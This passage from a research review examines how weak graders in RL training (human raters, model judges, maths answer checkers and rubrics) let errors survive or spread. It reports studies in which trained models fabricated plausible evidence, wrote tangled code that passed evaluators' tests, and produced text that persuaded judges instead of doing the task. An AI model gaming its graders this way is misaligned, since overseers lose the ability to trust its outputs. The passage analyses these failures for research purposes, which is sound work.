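How much this matters for training depends on why the raters disagree. If they differ only in strictness, a developer can ask for comparisons instead of scores, because a strict rater can still say which of two answers is better. Strictness explains some of the disagreement, since the most lenient psychiatrist gave an average score of 4.19 and the strictest gave 3.64. The intraclass correlation is also low when all the answers are of similar quality. But the psychiatrists also had different priorities. One looked first at whether an answer could hurt someone, another at whether it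 would lead the person to seek help, and the third at whether it suited the person's culture.

When such standards conflict, there is no gold label, so a grader's true-positive and false-positive rates are undefined. A developer who averages the scores trains the model towards a standard that none of the three psychiatrists holds. Some of the disagreement may also come from missing information. Psychiatrists normally know a patient's history and can observe the patient, but here they saw only one message and one reply, and each may have imagined a different patient.

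### Model judges in specialist fields

In an early test, a model judge's choices were closer to those of laypeople than to those of specialists, even though model judges are trained on far more medical and legal text than any layperson has read, and don't get tired. For *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 pick the better of two answers to 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health. Ten dietitians and ten laypeople also judged the diet answers, and ten clinical psychologists and ten laypeople judged the mental health answers.

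| Agreement on the better answer | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with laypeople | 80% | 80% |

Random guessing would give 50% agreement. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the specialists by four percentage points and lowered its agreement with the laypeople by the same amount.

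The judges' written reasons partly explain the gap. GPT-4 tended to rate more detailed answers as clearer, while specialists wanted short, plain answers, and psychologists worried that too much information could confuse or alarm a client. GPT-4 also overlooked some advice that specialists considered harmful. Szymanski and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that it picked up lay preferences from RLHF because most raters are laypeople. If they are right, a developer who replaces lay graders with such a judge saves money but still misses the problems that lay graders miss.

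The gap was much larger on a legal exam. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the exam that qualifies lawyers to sit on Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment in a case they have not seen before. The official examiners marked the models' judgments, and so did GPT-4o, which was given the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis. The table gives the examiners' mark first and GPT-4o's second.

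| | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik (a small Polish model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions (out of 30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (out of 30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Language and style (out of 10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (out of 100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50. The examiners gave all three models zero for their use of the law because the judgments merely repeated provisions from the exam paper, misapplied others or cited articles that do not exist. For the two stronger models, the examiners and GPT-4o nearly agreed about the language. The examiners said GPT-4.1's judgment "looks legitimate until you read it carefully" and admitted that they too had been fooled at first.

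Lack of knowledge cannot fully explain GPT-4o's marks, since it had the correct analysis. The marks also do not prove that it would reward polish in training, where only the differences between scores matter. But GPT-4o's marking removed most of these differences. It gave all three models 28 for their use of the law and reduced a 29-point gap between GPT-4.1 and Bielik to three points.

None of the three judgments was right, so Karp and colleagues could not test whether GPT-4o would have ranked a correct but plainly written one above or below them. Their result suggests a false-positive rate close to 1, based on three texts about one case. They did not measure the true-positive rate, so J could be slightly positive, zero or negative.

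Weakness also doesn't follow the boundaries between fields neatly. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave models the guidelines that human experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine, and compared the models' labels with the experts'. Four models without extended reasoning got between 83.5% and 86.5% right on one legal dataset, and between 43% and 47% on another. Finance and biomedicine fell in between, so law had both the highest and the lowest accuracy, which a single error rate for the field would hide. Telling the models to think step by step made all four slightly less accurate on average. Two reasoning models did a little better, but in most comparisons the difference was not statistically significant.

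The judges in all three studies are now well out of date. Newer judges have more knowledge, but they also grade newer models, whose mistakes are probably harder to spot.

### Grading a question the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues found in *No Free Labels* (2025) that model judges agreed with human annotators much less on questions the judges could not answer correctly themselves. These gaps in knowledge would matter less if models could recognise good answers they could not have written, as people often can. Giving the judges reference answers written by people helped a great deal. A weak judge with good references even did better than a stronger judge with model-written ones.

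Model judges that grade without a reference answer are least accurate on the questions they would answer worst themselves, so their weaknesses are fairly predictable. If the model in training comes from the same generation as its judge, it will probably make most of its mistakes on those questions too.

Knowing the answer doesn't guarantee that a grader will catch an error either. In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues gave their three models 100 medical exam questions, and the models answered between 87% and 91% correctly. When the prompt also contained a hint naming a wrong option as the correct one, accuracy fell to between 13% and 26%. A judge reading a confident wrong answer is in a similar position, although a hint stated as fact has a stronger influence than an answer submitted for marking.

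### Mistakes that models share

Using several models as judges helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If three independent judges each accepted 30% of wrong answers, all three would accept the same wrong answer less than 3% of the time. But models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company had more mistakes in common, but the larger and more accurate models also shared many mistakes across companies.

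In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues found that model judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A misconception that the judge shares with the model is worse for training than ignorance in the judge. A judge that doesn't know the answer may accept everything, but one that shares the model's false belief will accept the wrong answer and reject the right one. On those questions J is negative, even if the judge is very accurate in the field as a whole.

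Letting the judges discuss their verdicts helps only partly. Tseng and colleagues had three models label each text independently, then read one another's reasons and revise their labels up to twice. Agreement became almost perfect and accuracy rose, but the group still sometimes settled on a wrong label when at least one model had started with the correct one. One model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its label whether it was right or wrong. When a panel with such a model is unanimous, the other models may simply have given way.

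### Answer checkers

A program that grades by comparing a final answer with a stored one is unaffected by eloquence, but small changes in notation can make it reject a correct answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four widely used mathematics checkers on correct answers rewritten without changing their value, for example by adding a full stop, so every rejection was a mistake. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of them were the same software in different settings, and they disagreed about half of the time. Spaces and punctuation caused 93% of that software's failures in its default setting.

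A model in training can learn to leave out a full stop, much as the models in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* switched to a format that their grader accepted. Other grading failures are harder to avoid because they depend on the kind of answer a problem requires. One of Xin's checkers could not process sets, so a model would get no reward for solving a problem whose answer is a set. Some branches of mathematics have many more such answers than others, although kinds of answer are not themselves fields of expertise.

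The same checker also accepted some wrong answers because it ignores differences of up to 0.01%. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the true value was below 10,000, and accepted every one when the true value was 10,000 or more. Such small differences hardly matter for a measurement, but in a counting problem an answer that is off by one is wrong. Xin did not train any models, so how much this would matter in practice is unknown.

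### Which weaknesses favour polished wrong answers

Errors from haste, fatigue and differences in strictness are the closest to random. They affect different graders on different answers, so over many judgments they mostly slow learning. A checker that rejects a right answer because of a full stop makes the same mistake every time, but that mistake withholds reward from right answers without rewarding wrong ones. The psychiatrists' disagreement was also systematic, but it came from conflicting standards and did not favour polished answers.

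Lack of knowledge is harder to classify, because its effect depends on the model as well as the grader. Judging by fluency works tolerably well when fluent answers also tend to be right, which may be why the laypeople in Shekar and colleagues' study still slightly favored accurate answers. If a model's wrong answers were more polished than its right ones, the same laypeople could cause migration instead of concentration.

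The weaknesses most likely to cause errors to migrate are therefore GPT-4's preference for detailed answers, laypeople's preference for answers that are easy to follow, and misconceptions that a judge shares with the model it grades. The evidence for the first two is indirect, because none of these studies asked graders to choose between a polished wrong answer and a plain right one to the same question. Shekar and colleagues came closest. In their study, laypeople accepted 87% of inaccurate AI answers and 81% of doctors' answers, but the difference was not significant and the questions were not matched.

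The most dangerous weakness could well be that graders can't see what an agent did, although none of these studies measured this in AI agents. An agent that skips a step and reports success looks better than one that admits it got stuck. Adding graders doesn't help, because everyone who sees only the report will make the same mistake. Researchers have separately tested whether training exploits such weaknesses, using people who had only a few minutes to check answers about a text or a computer program.

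## Training on human approval: the reading and programming experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small models on stand-ins for human approval and then gave people a few minutes to check each answer. This was the first direct test of whether ordinary training on approval makes wrong answers harder for real evaluators to catch. Two months earlier, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, had shown that a model can learn to fool hurried people, but they had deliberately rewarded the model for wrong solutions that a smaller model accepted.

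### Three rewards, two tasks

The experiment measures each answer in three ways. True correctness is the gold label. The human rating is a person's judgment, made in limited time. The training proxy is an automatic score that replaces the human rating during training. The model is trained on the proxy alone, so it learns to mislead people only if whatever raises the proxy score also happens to convince them.

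The reading task uses a dataset called QuALITY. The model chooses between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and argues for its choice. Several people with no time limit had already determined the right answer. The programming task uses a benchmark called APPS. The model writes a Python program, which counts as correct only if it passes all of the problem's tests. Problems have 34 tests on average.

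Wen and colleagues used Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming, both with seven billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate good examples. For reading, they tried two reward models. They trained the task-specific one on human judgments of answers to the same kind of question, taken from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). They trained the general one on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two models' replies.

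No comparable collection of human verdicts existed for programming, so the researchers ran a pilot study to see how their evaluators worked. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The proxy therefore rewarded any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests, the two that the untrained model's programs passed most often. The proxy's correlation with the human ratings was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's ratings and 0.49 between true correctness and the human ratings.

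The evaluators were 35 fluent readers (mostly teachers, writers, editors and students) and 10 computer science or electronic engineering students who knew Python. Readers could see the passage and had three minutes per answer. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, while programmers earned between $1 and $9 depending on whether they were right and how sure they were. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from before or after training, and none saw the same question twice.

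### More approval, all of it for wrong answers

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely moved. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, puts the change under the general reward at −1.8 points.

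These figures also show which answers gained the extra approval. Adding the approval rate to the error rate counts every accepted wrong answer twice (as an approval and as an error) and every right answer once (as one or the other), which gives

change in wrong answers accepted = (change in approval + change in error rate − change in correctness) ÷ 2

Under the general reward this is (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) ÷ 2 = 9.3 points, so wrong answers account for nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. If correctness didn't change in programming, wrong programs account for the whole rise there. On the same assumption, the task-specific reward did worse, because evaluators accepted about 11 points more wrong answers and about 5 points fewer right ones.

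The models chose the right answer to about half of the reading questions, so Youden's index (J) is about 1 minus twice the evaluators' error rate. It fell from 0.18 to 0.04 under the general reward, and from 0.14 to −0.17 under the task-specific one, where the evaluators became less accurate than chance. The selection arithmetic predicts that training the model further on these evaluators' verdicts would have started to increase reading errors, but nobody ran that experiment.

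The evaluators kept trying after the model was trained. Readers still used their full three minutes, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Depending on the setup, between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after training, so the result did not come from a few gullible people. The programming result is statistically the weakest (p = 0.049, with ten evaluators). The false-positive rates rest on only about a hundred wrong answers per model, because Wen and colleagues counted only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

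As a control, they trained models directly on true correctness. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the proxies. This suggests that the harm came from flaws in the proxies rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But rewarding correctness does not guarantee answers that people can check. The reading model trained this way gave generally unconvincing arguments that left evaluators unsure, and Kirchner and colleagues found that training on correctness alone made solutions to school maths problems harder for people under time pressure to judge.

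### What the wrong answers looked like

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence. Before training, this evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After training, it included plausible quotations and statistics, and one evaluator cited such statistics as the reason for agreeing. The untrained model also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made its faulty reasoning obvious. The trained model defended the same answer throughout, and the flaws in its reasoning were subtler.

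The trained model's wrong programs tended to pass the three to five tests that evaluators wrote, while the untrained model's usually failed the first one. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but evaluators identified only the untrained model's program as wrong. The trained model also split its programs into fewer functions and used more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on their tests instead of reading the code. It wrote fewer lines of the kind experienced programmers check first, such as those that might read past the end of a list.

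Wen and colleagues also adapted an automated detector called a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The method had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the programs in this experiment.

### How much selection alone could produce

Some or all of this concealment could come from selection rather than learned persuasion. By the earlier variance formula, one round of selection would raise the false-positive rate on the reading task from 41.0% to 65.1% if different wrong answers' chances of acceptance had a standard deviation of about 31 percentage points. This would happen if, for example, evaluators accepted half of the untrained model's wrong answers 10% of the time and the other half 72% of the time. For programming, rates of 6% and 53%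 would be enough to produce the observed increase.

Such differences are believable, given how easily people spotted an argument that changed sides halfway through. But they must be differences between wrong answers to the same question, since the false-positive rates cover only questions that both versions got wrong. Each reading question has only one wrong option, so only the argument can vary. Training also selected answers with the proxy, which matches people's verdicts imperfectly. For both reasons, one round of selection would need a wider spread than the formula suggests, but reinforcement learning amounts to many rounds. The actual spread is unknown because evaluators judged only one answer per question from each version.

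Khan and colleagues found that selection without any training can have a similar effect. They had a model argue for an assigned answer, right or wrong, to a judge who could not see the story. When they sampled several arguments and kept the most persuasive, a model judge became less accurate because the selection helped the wrong side more than the right side. When two models argued for opposite answers, the same selection method made the judge more accurate. Wen and colleagues' evaluators heard only one side, but they could read the passage.

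So selection could plausibly account for most or even all of the rise. Wen and colleagues suggest that the programming model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests, but a simpler explanation is that programs that pass two easy tests tend to pass other easy tests. The evaluators are equally misled under either explanation. The difference matters more for the effects of longer training, because a model that learns to persuade can produce new kinds of wrong answers.

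### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll tried to build on the experiment and in December 2025 published a critique of it, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the reward models for the reading task were never given the story. The model in training received only its opening, because the code cut the text off after 482 tokens. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it rated 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as insufficient to answer the question. In those cases the model can't work out the right answer and the reward model can't recognise it, so the model can learn little except to argue better. When they re-ran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time.

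They then repeated the training under the general reward, this time giving both the model and the reward model the whole story. This required a newer model that could process longer texts, Llama 3.1, and they also had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result entirely to the missing text, but another of their runs does not fit that explanation. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern they call reward hacking, in which training reward rises while correctness falls, did not return. The newer model or the new prompts must therefore explain part of the difference. The team could do only a few runs and did not test these two changes separately.

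Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation in their corrected experiment. After the corrected training, 28% of answers were still wrong, and it is unknown whether these were more convincing than the wrong answers before training. The critique does undermine the claim that standard RLHF raises approval without improving correctness, at least for this reading task. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how strongly the original experiment shows it.

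The programming result stands up better. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, though they did not re-run the training.

Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, since real evaluators also work with limited information. This is a reasonable defence of the reward model, and a table in their paper lists its inputs, which don't include the story. It is less convincing for the model in training, because developers don't normally hide the text from a model that has to answer questions about it, and the paper never mentions that the text was shortened.

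### Graders who know less

The flaw in the reward model makes the experiment more relevant to the question of expertise, because a grader that has never seen the story is an extreme case of a grader who doesn't know the subject. Wen and colleagues did not set out to study expertise, and they list the lack of evaluators with different levels of ability among their limitations. Chandna and colleagues' last two runs come closer to testing its effect, since accuracy stayed near chance when the grader lacked the story and reached 72% when the grader had it. But the model in training also gained the full story in the second of these runs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the grader's knowledge from the effect of the model's.

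The two tasks also cannot be treated as a comparison between two fields. Before training, evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers in reading (41 to 47%) than in programming (30%). After training, this false-positive rate rose by about 24 percentage points in reading and 18 in programming. The pattern is consistent with training hiding more errors where evaluators were weaker to begin with, but the tasks also differed in the model, the proxy, the time limit and the people, any of which could explain the gap. Error rates within each task hardly changed, so the experiment is evidence that training concealed errors. Wen and colleagues trained and tested each model on a single task, so their experiment cannot show whether errors move from one field to another.

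No one seems to have repeated the human part of the experiment since, with or without the corrections, so the best evidence on human evaluators still comes from two seven-billion-parameter models and 45 people. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), which builds on Kirchner and colleagues' method for making solutions easier to check, leaves tests with people to future work. Studies with model judges have gone further. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the judges ended up accepting between 47% and 99% of the trained models' wrong answers.

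## Training against model judges and checklists

Model judges are cheap enough for researchers to repeat an experiment many times, changing one thing at a time, which nobody has managed with human evaluators. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) did this with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each answer is a single number, so comparing it with the answer key immediately gives a gold label.

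### A judge without the answer key

Zhou had each model write four answers to every training question and grade them without seeing the answer key. After two rounds of training on these grades, Zhou tested the model on 1,319 new questions. Zhou switched off extended reasoning, which kept the model's accuracy low and left many wrong answers for it to grade. The main results are for a model with four billion parameters.

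| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Right answers | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Share of wrong answers the judge accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |

The model made about as many mistakes as before, but the judge caught fewer than a tenth of them instead of a third, so the change was almost entirely concealment. When the untrained model judged answers to a sample of 128 questions, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose similarly, from 65% to 89%. The lower catch rate was therefore not simply due to the judge becoming laxer along with the model.

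In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap between the judge's pass rate and true accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, so the inflation came from the judge's verdicts rather than the training method. But accuracy rose by only three points even with perfect grading, so the flat accuracy in the main experiment is weak evidence of how much the judge's mistakes limited the model's improvement.

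A judge's pass rate can exceed true accuracy only if the judge accepts wrong answers, so this inflation can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. With reasoning switched back on, the model got 84% of a related set of questions right, which capped the inflation at 16 points. After training it was 9 points, although the judge still accepted 54% of the remaining wrong answers. So fields where the model is usually wrong leave the most room for the judge to approve mistakes, even if the judge is no worse there than elsewhere.

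Judges that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers. A Llama judge's false-positive rate rose from 48% to 57%, and a Gemma judge's from 76% to 92%. Even a panel that required both of them and the original judge to agree accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 65% after it. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the reward, the share rose to 73%. This fits the evidence that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

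However, the judge got 93% of the problems right when it solved them without seeing anyone else's answer, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it accepted these answers. Instructing it to solve each problem before grading still left its false-positive rate at 72%. Requiring it to write down its own answer first cut the rate to 1.2%, even when it could see the other answer. Zhou then trained a model with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the model's answer and accepted only answers that matched its own. That judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

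Making a model judge commit to its own solution before grading helps only if the judge can do the task. On programming problems, this step made a judge with eight billion parameters overrate its top-rated programs less, but a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, overrated them slightly more. The step helps a judge use knowledge it already has, so a judge without that knowledge needs something else, such as an answer key or a program that runs the code.

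The programming experiment involved no training. Zhou sampled 16 programs per problem and kept the one the judge rated highest. Compared with taking a single program, this widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 20 to 59 points, while the share of programs that worked rose only from 27% to 29%. Selection alone can therefore produce this pattern, but training doesn't always do so. When Zhou repeated the maths experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's pass rate rose in three of five runs and stayed roughly level in the other two.

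### Better judges, shallower exploitation

How badly a judge fares might depend on its own quality or on how much better it is than the model it is grading. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* compares these explanations using 12 model-judge pairings, again on GSM8K and without the answer key. The models had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion.

The study measures a judge's quality by how often it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where guessing would give 0.5. The study counts an answer as accepted if its score exceeds a threshold that 80% of correct answers passed before training. The table shows results for the smaller model, which started at 33% accuracy.

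| Judge | Quality at the start | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
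| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |

The model lost most of its ability when trained against the weakest judges. When the same training recipe rewarded correct answers, its accuracy was 32%, so the recipe alone did not cause the loss. This is the clearest case so far of migration in the sense that errors rise in absolute terms because the grader is weak. But it compares graders on only one kind of question, so it doesn't show whether errors differ across fields under the same grader.

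Every judge started with a Youden's index between 0.35 and 0.64. That would predict fewer errors if each judge were equally likely to accept any wrong answer, but training favoured the wrong answers that scored best. Once a judge accepted 99% of wrong answers, its index could be no higher than 0.01. The runs had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, so the damage may be worse than it would be in practice.

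For each of the 12 pairings, the study measured the depth of exploitation by dividing the rise in the judge's false-positive rate during training by the largest rise possible. For the best judge in the table, the rate rose by 31 of a possible 84 points, a depth of 0.37. Depth correlated with the judge's quality at −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), meaning that models tended to exploit better judges less deeply. Within each family of judges, models also exploited the larger one less deeply. Size predicted depth poorly across families, since the depth for judges with seven or eight billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

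The correlation with the judge's lead over the model was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero, but 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations. Two comparisons planned in advance were evidence against the judge's lead as an explanation. In one, the judge with the larger lead reached a depth of one half 3.5 times sooner. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they graded, and the exception solved the problems about as well as its model did. The study therefore provides little evidence about models that are clearly more capable than their judges.

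Rewarding correct answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, while no judge produced an average gain above 4 points at any checkpoint. So the judges' errors probably reduced how much this model learned. Rewarding correct answers raised the smaller model's accuracy by 2.2 points, which could be due to chance.

The accepted mistakes were ordinary ones. Of 220 that an AI agent classified, 127 came from a wrong plan (such as a missing step), 54 from arithmetic slips and 28 from misreading the question. In one answer that the best judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. In most pairings, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones, so the models were not winning approval by padding their answers.

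### Which mistakes a model learns

A weak judge accepts many kinds of wrong answer, and a model will learn only some of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which. Their judges do see the correct answer, yet most of them still sometimes accept replies that contain no solution. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 kinds of such reply. For each one they measured, before training, how often the model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The product of the two is the flaw's exposure:

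exposure = model's rate of producing the flaw × judge's false-positive rate for it

Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. If 4% of them contain a flaw that the judge accepts 30% of the time, the judge rewards that flaw about three times per step. If another flaw appears in only 0.3% of answers but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the judge rewards it about 0.7 times per step. The judge is much worse at catching the second flaw, but training reinforces the first about four times as often.

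Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in 36 main runs with seven judges, and the model exploited its judge in 12 of them. In all 12, the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the flaw's false-positive rate multiplied by how often the model produced it. That flaw had the highest false-positive rate in only six of the runs and was the most frequently produced in only two. In five runs it led on neither measure.

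In a more direct test, they gave the model just two flaws in six further runs, one that it produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often, and recorded their prediction in advance. Exposure correctly predicted which flaw the model would exploit in all six runs. It also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin, which seemed to be after a few hundred rewarded answers, whatever the judge.

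But only 19 of 174,760 answers from the original model contained any of these flaws, so Lyu and colleagues had to add them to its earlier training data. In three control runs without this step, the model never exploited its judge, even though it was the most vulnerable judge tested. So, as the theory predicted, a grader's blind spot does damage only if the model makes the corresponding mistake often enough.

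The same reasoning applies to fields. A grader might accept 80% of wrong answers in astronomy, where the model is wrong 2% of the time, and 30% of wrong answers in law, where it is wrong 40% of the time. Out of 100 answers in each field, the grader would approve about two mistakes in astronomy and 12 in law, so most of the approved mistakes would be in law, the field the grader knows better. Zhou multiplied the same two quantities, the share of wrong answers and the false-positive rate, to rank settings by how vulnerable they were before training. That ranking matched how large the inflation later became.

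Difficulty also affects which flaws training can reinforce. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 matched pairs of experiments, each with one run on hard problems and one on easy problems. The model exploited its judge in seven of the hard runs and none of the easy ones. Training reinforces a flaw only if the judge accepts answers with that flaw more often than the average answer to the same question. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 60 to 70% of answers to easy ones. A flaw that the judge accepts half the time therefore beats the average on hard problems but not on easy ones.

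On hard problems, each flawed answer the grader accepted also changed the model about 2.6 times as much, because an accepted answer stood out more from its group. The two sets of problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. If the pattern holds more widely, the risk is greatest in fields where the grader is weak and the model seldom finds the right answer, as is likely in specialist fields.

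### Flaws that appear late

Exposure measured before training predicts only the first flaw a model exploits. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second flaw later replaced the first, and in each case the judge accepted the second more often. Once most answers in a group have the first flaw, the group's average acceptance rate is roughly that flaw's rate, so only a flaw with a higher rate can still become more common. With longer training, the flaw a model exploits therefore depends more on the judge's weaknesses and less on the model's initial habits.

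A model can also learn behaviour that was hard to foresee at the start of training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained three models for up to 1,200 steps on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. They treated the verdicts of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold label and also used its verdicts to train smaller judges. Some of these judges scored a response immediately, while others reasoned about it first.

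Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up with near-perfect scores from that judge and falling scores from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the fall. Models trained with reasoning judges appeared to do far better, as their scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then steeply.

When Liu and colleagues read the responses, they found that one of the best-scoring models had stopped doing what users asked and instead produced text that persuaded a judge to give it high marks. On a public creative-writing test, GPT-4.1, acting as the judge, preferred the model's responses to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons.

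 GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training.

The judges' test results did not predict this. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, agreement with gpt-oss-120b was 87.8 for the largest non-reasoning judge and 85.9 for the smaller of the two main reasoning judges, yet they led to opposite outcomes. Reasoning judges that had not learned from gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning led to the same falling scores as the non-reasoning ones. This may be because the successful judges had copied gpt-oss-120b's blind spots along with its standards. Either way, anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that reasoning judges solved the problem.

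### What checklists leave out

Liu and colleagues also gave their largest non-reasoning judge a checklist for each request. Its agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose to 89.7, but the models being trained still exploited the judge. Developers often use such checklists, called rubrics, for questions without a single right answer. A model judge marks each item as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of items met.

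In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and scientific questions, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) in some runs and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in others. The reference was a panel of three leading models, which agreed with human experts about as well as experts agree with one another.

The weak judge was worse at science, where it wrongly credited 19.8% of all checklist items before training, compared with 10.3% in medicine. Mahmoud and colleagues then measured what share of the items for which a model had newly gained credit were rejected by the whole panel. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both fields, with no upward trend.

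Even with the weak judge, training raised the share of checklist points that the panel awarded from 25% to 36% in medicine and from 30% to 35% in science. Science, where the grading was weaker, improved less, as the concentration claim predicts. But each field had its own model, questions and checklists, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setup only once. In addition, most unmet checklist points are omissions rather than false statements.

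A different problem remained with the strong judge. When the panel compared medical answers using the checklist, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without the checklist, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel also rated the answers on scales from 1 to 7.

| | Untrained model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
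| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All the questions were medical, so this is migration across the qualities of an answer, not across fields. Training improved what the checklists measured at the expense of what they mostly ignored. Items that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that require the judge to check whether the answer's statements are true carried 3.6%. Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers faced a similar incentive when their pay depended on test scores.

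Factual correctness may have fallen because the model's answers nearly tripled in length, rather than because it lost medical knowledge. Longer answers contain more claims. As answers to a question met more of the checklist items that reward including information, they tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false hardly changed. If one claim in ten is wrong, a patient encounters two mistakes in an answer with 20 claims and five in an answer with 50.

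Checklists can also reduce the expertise a judge needs. If an item states a medical fact, the judge can check whether the answer mentions it without knowing any medicine, because whoever wrote the list supplied that knowledge. The list doesn't help the judge assess anything else in the answer, so a false claim that no item anticipates usually doesn't lower the score.

### Adding up the items

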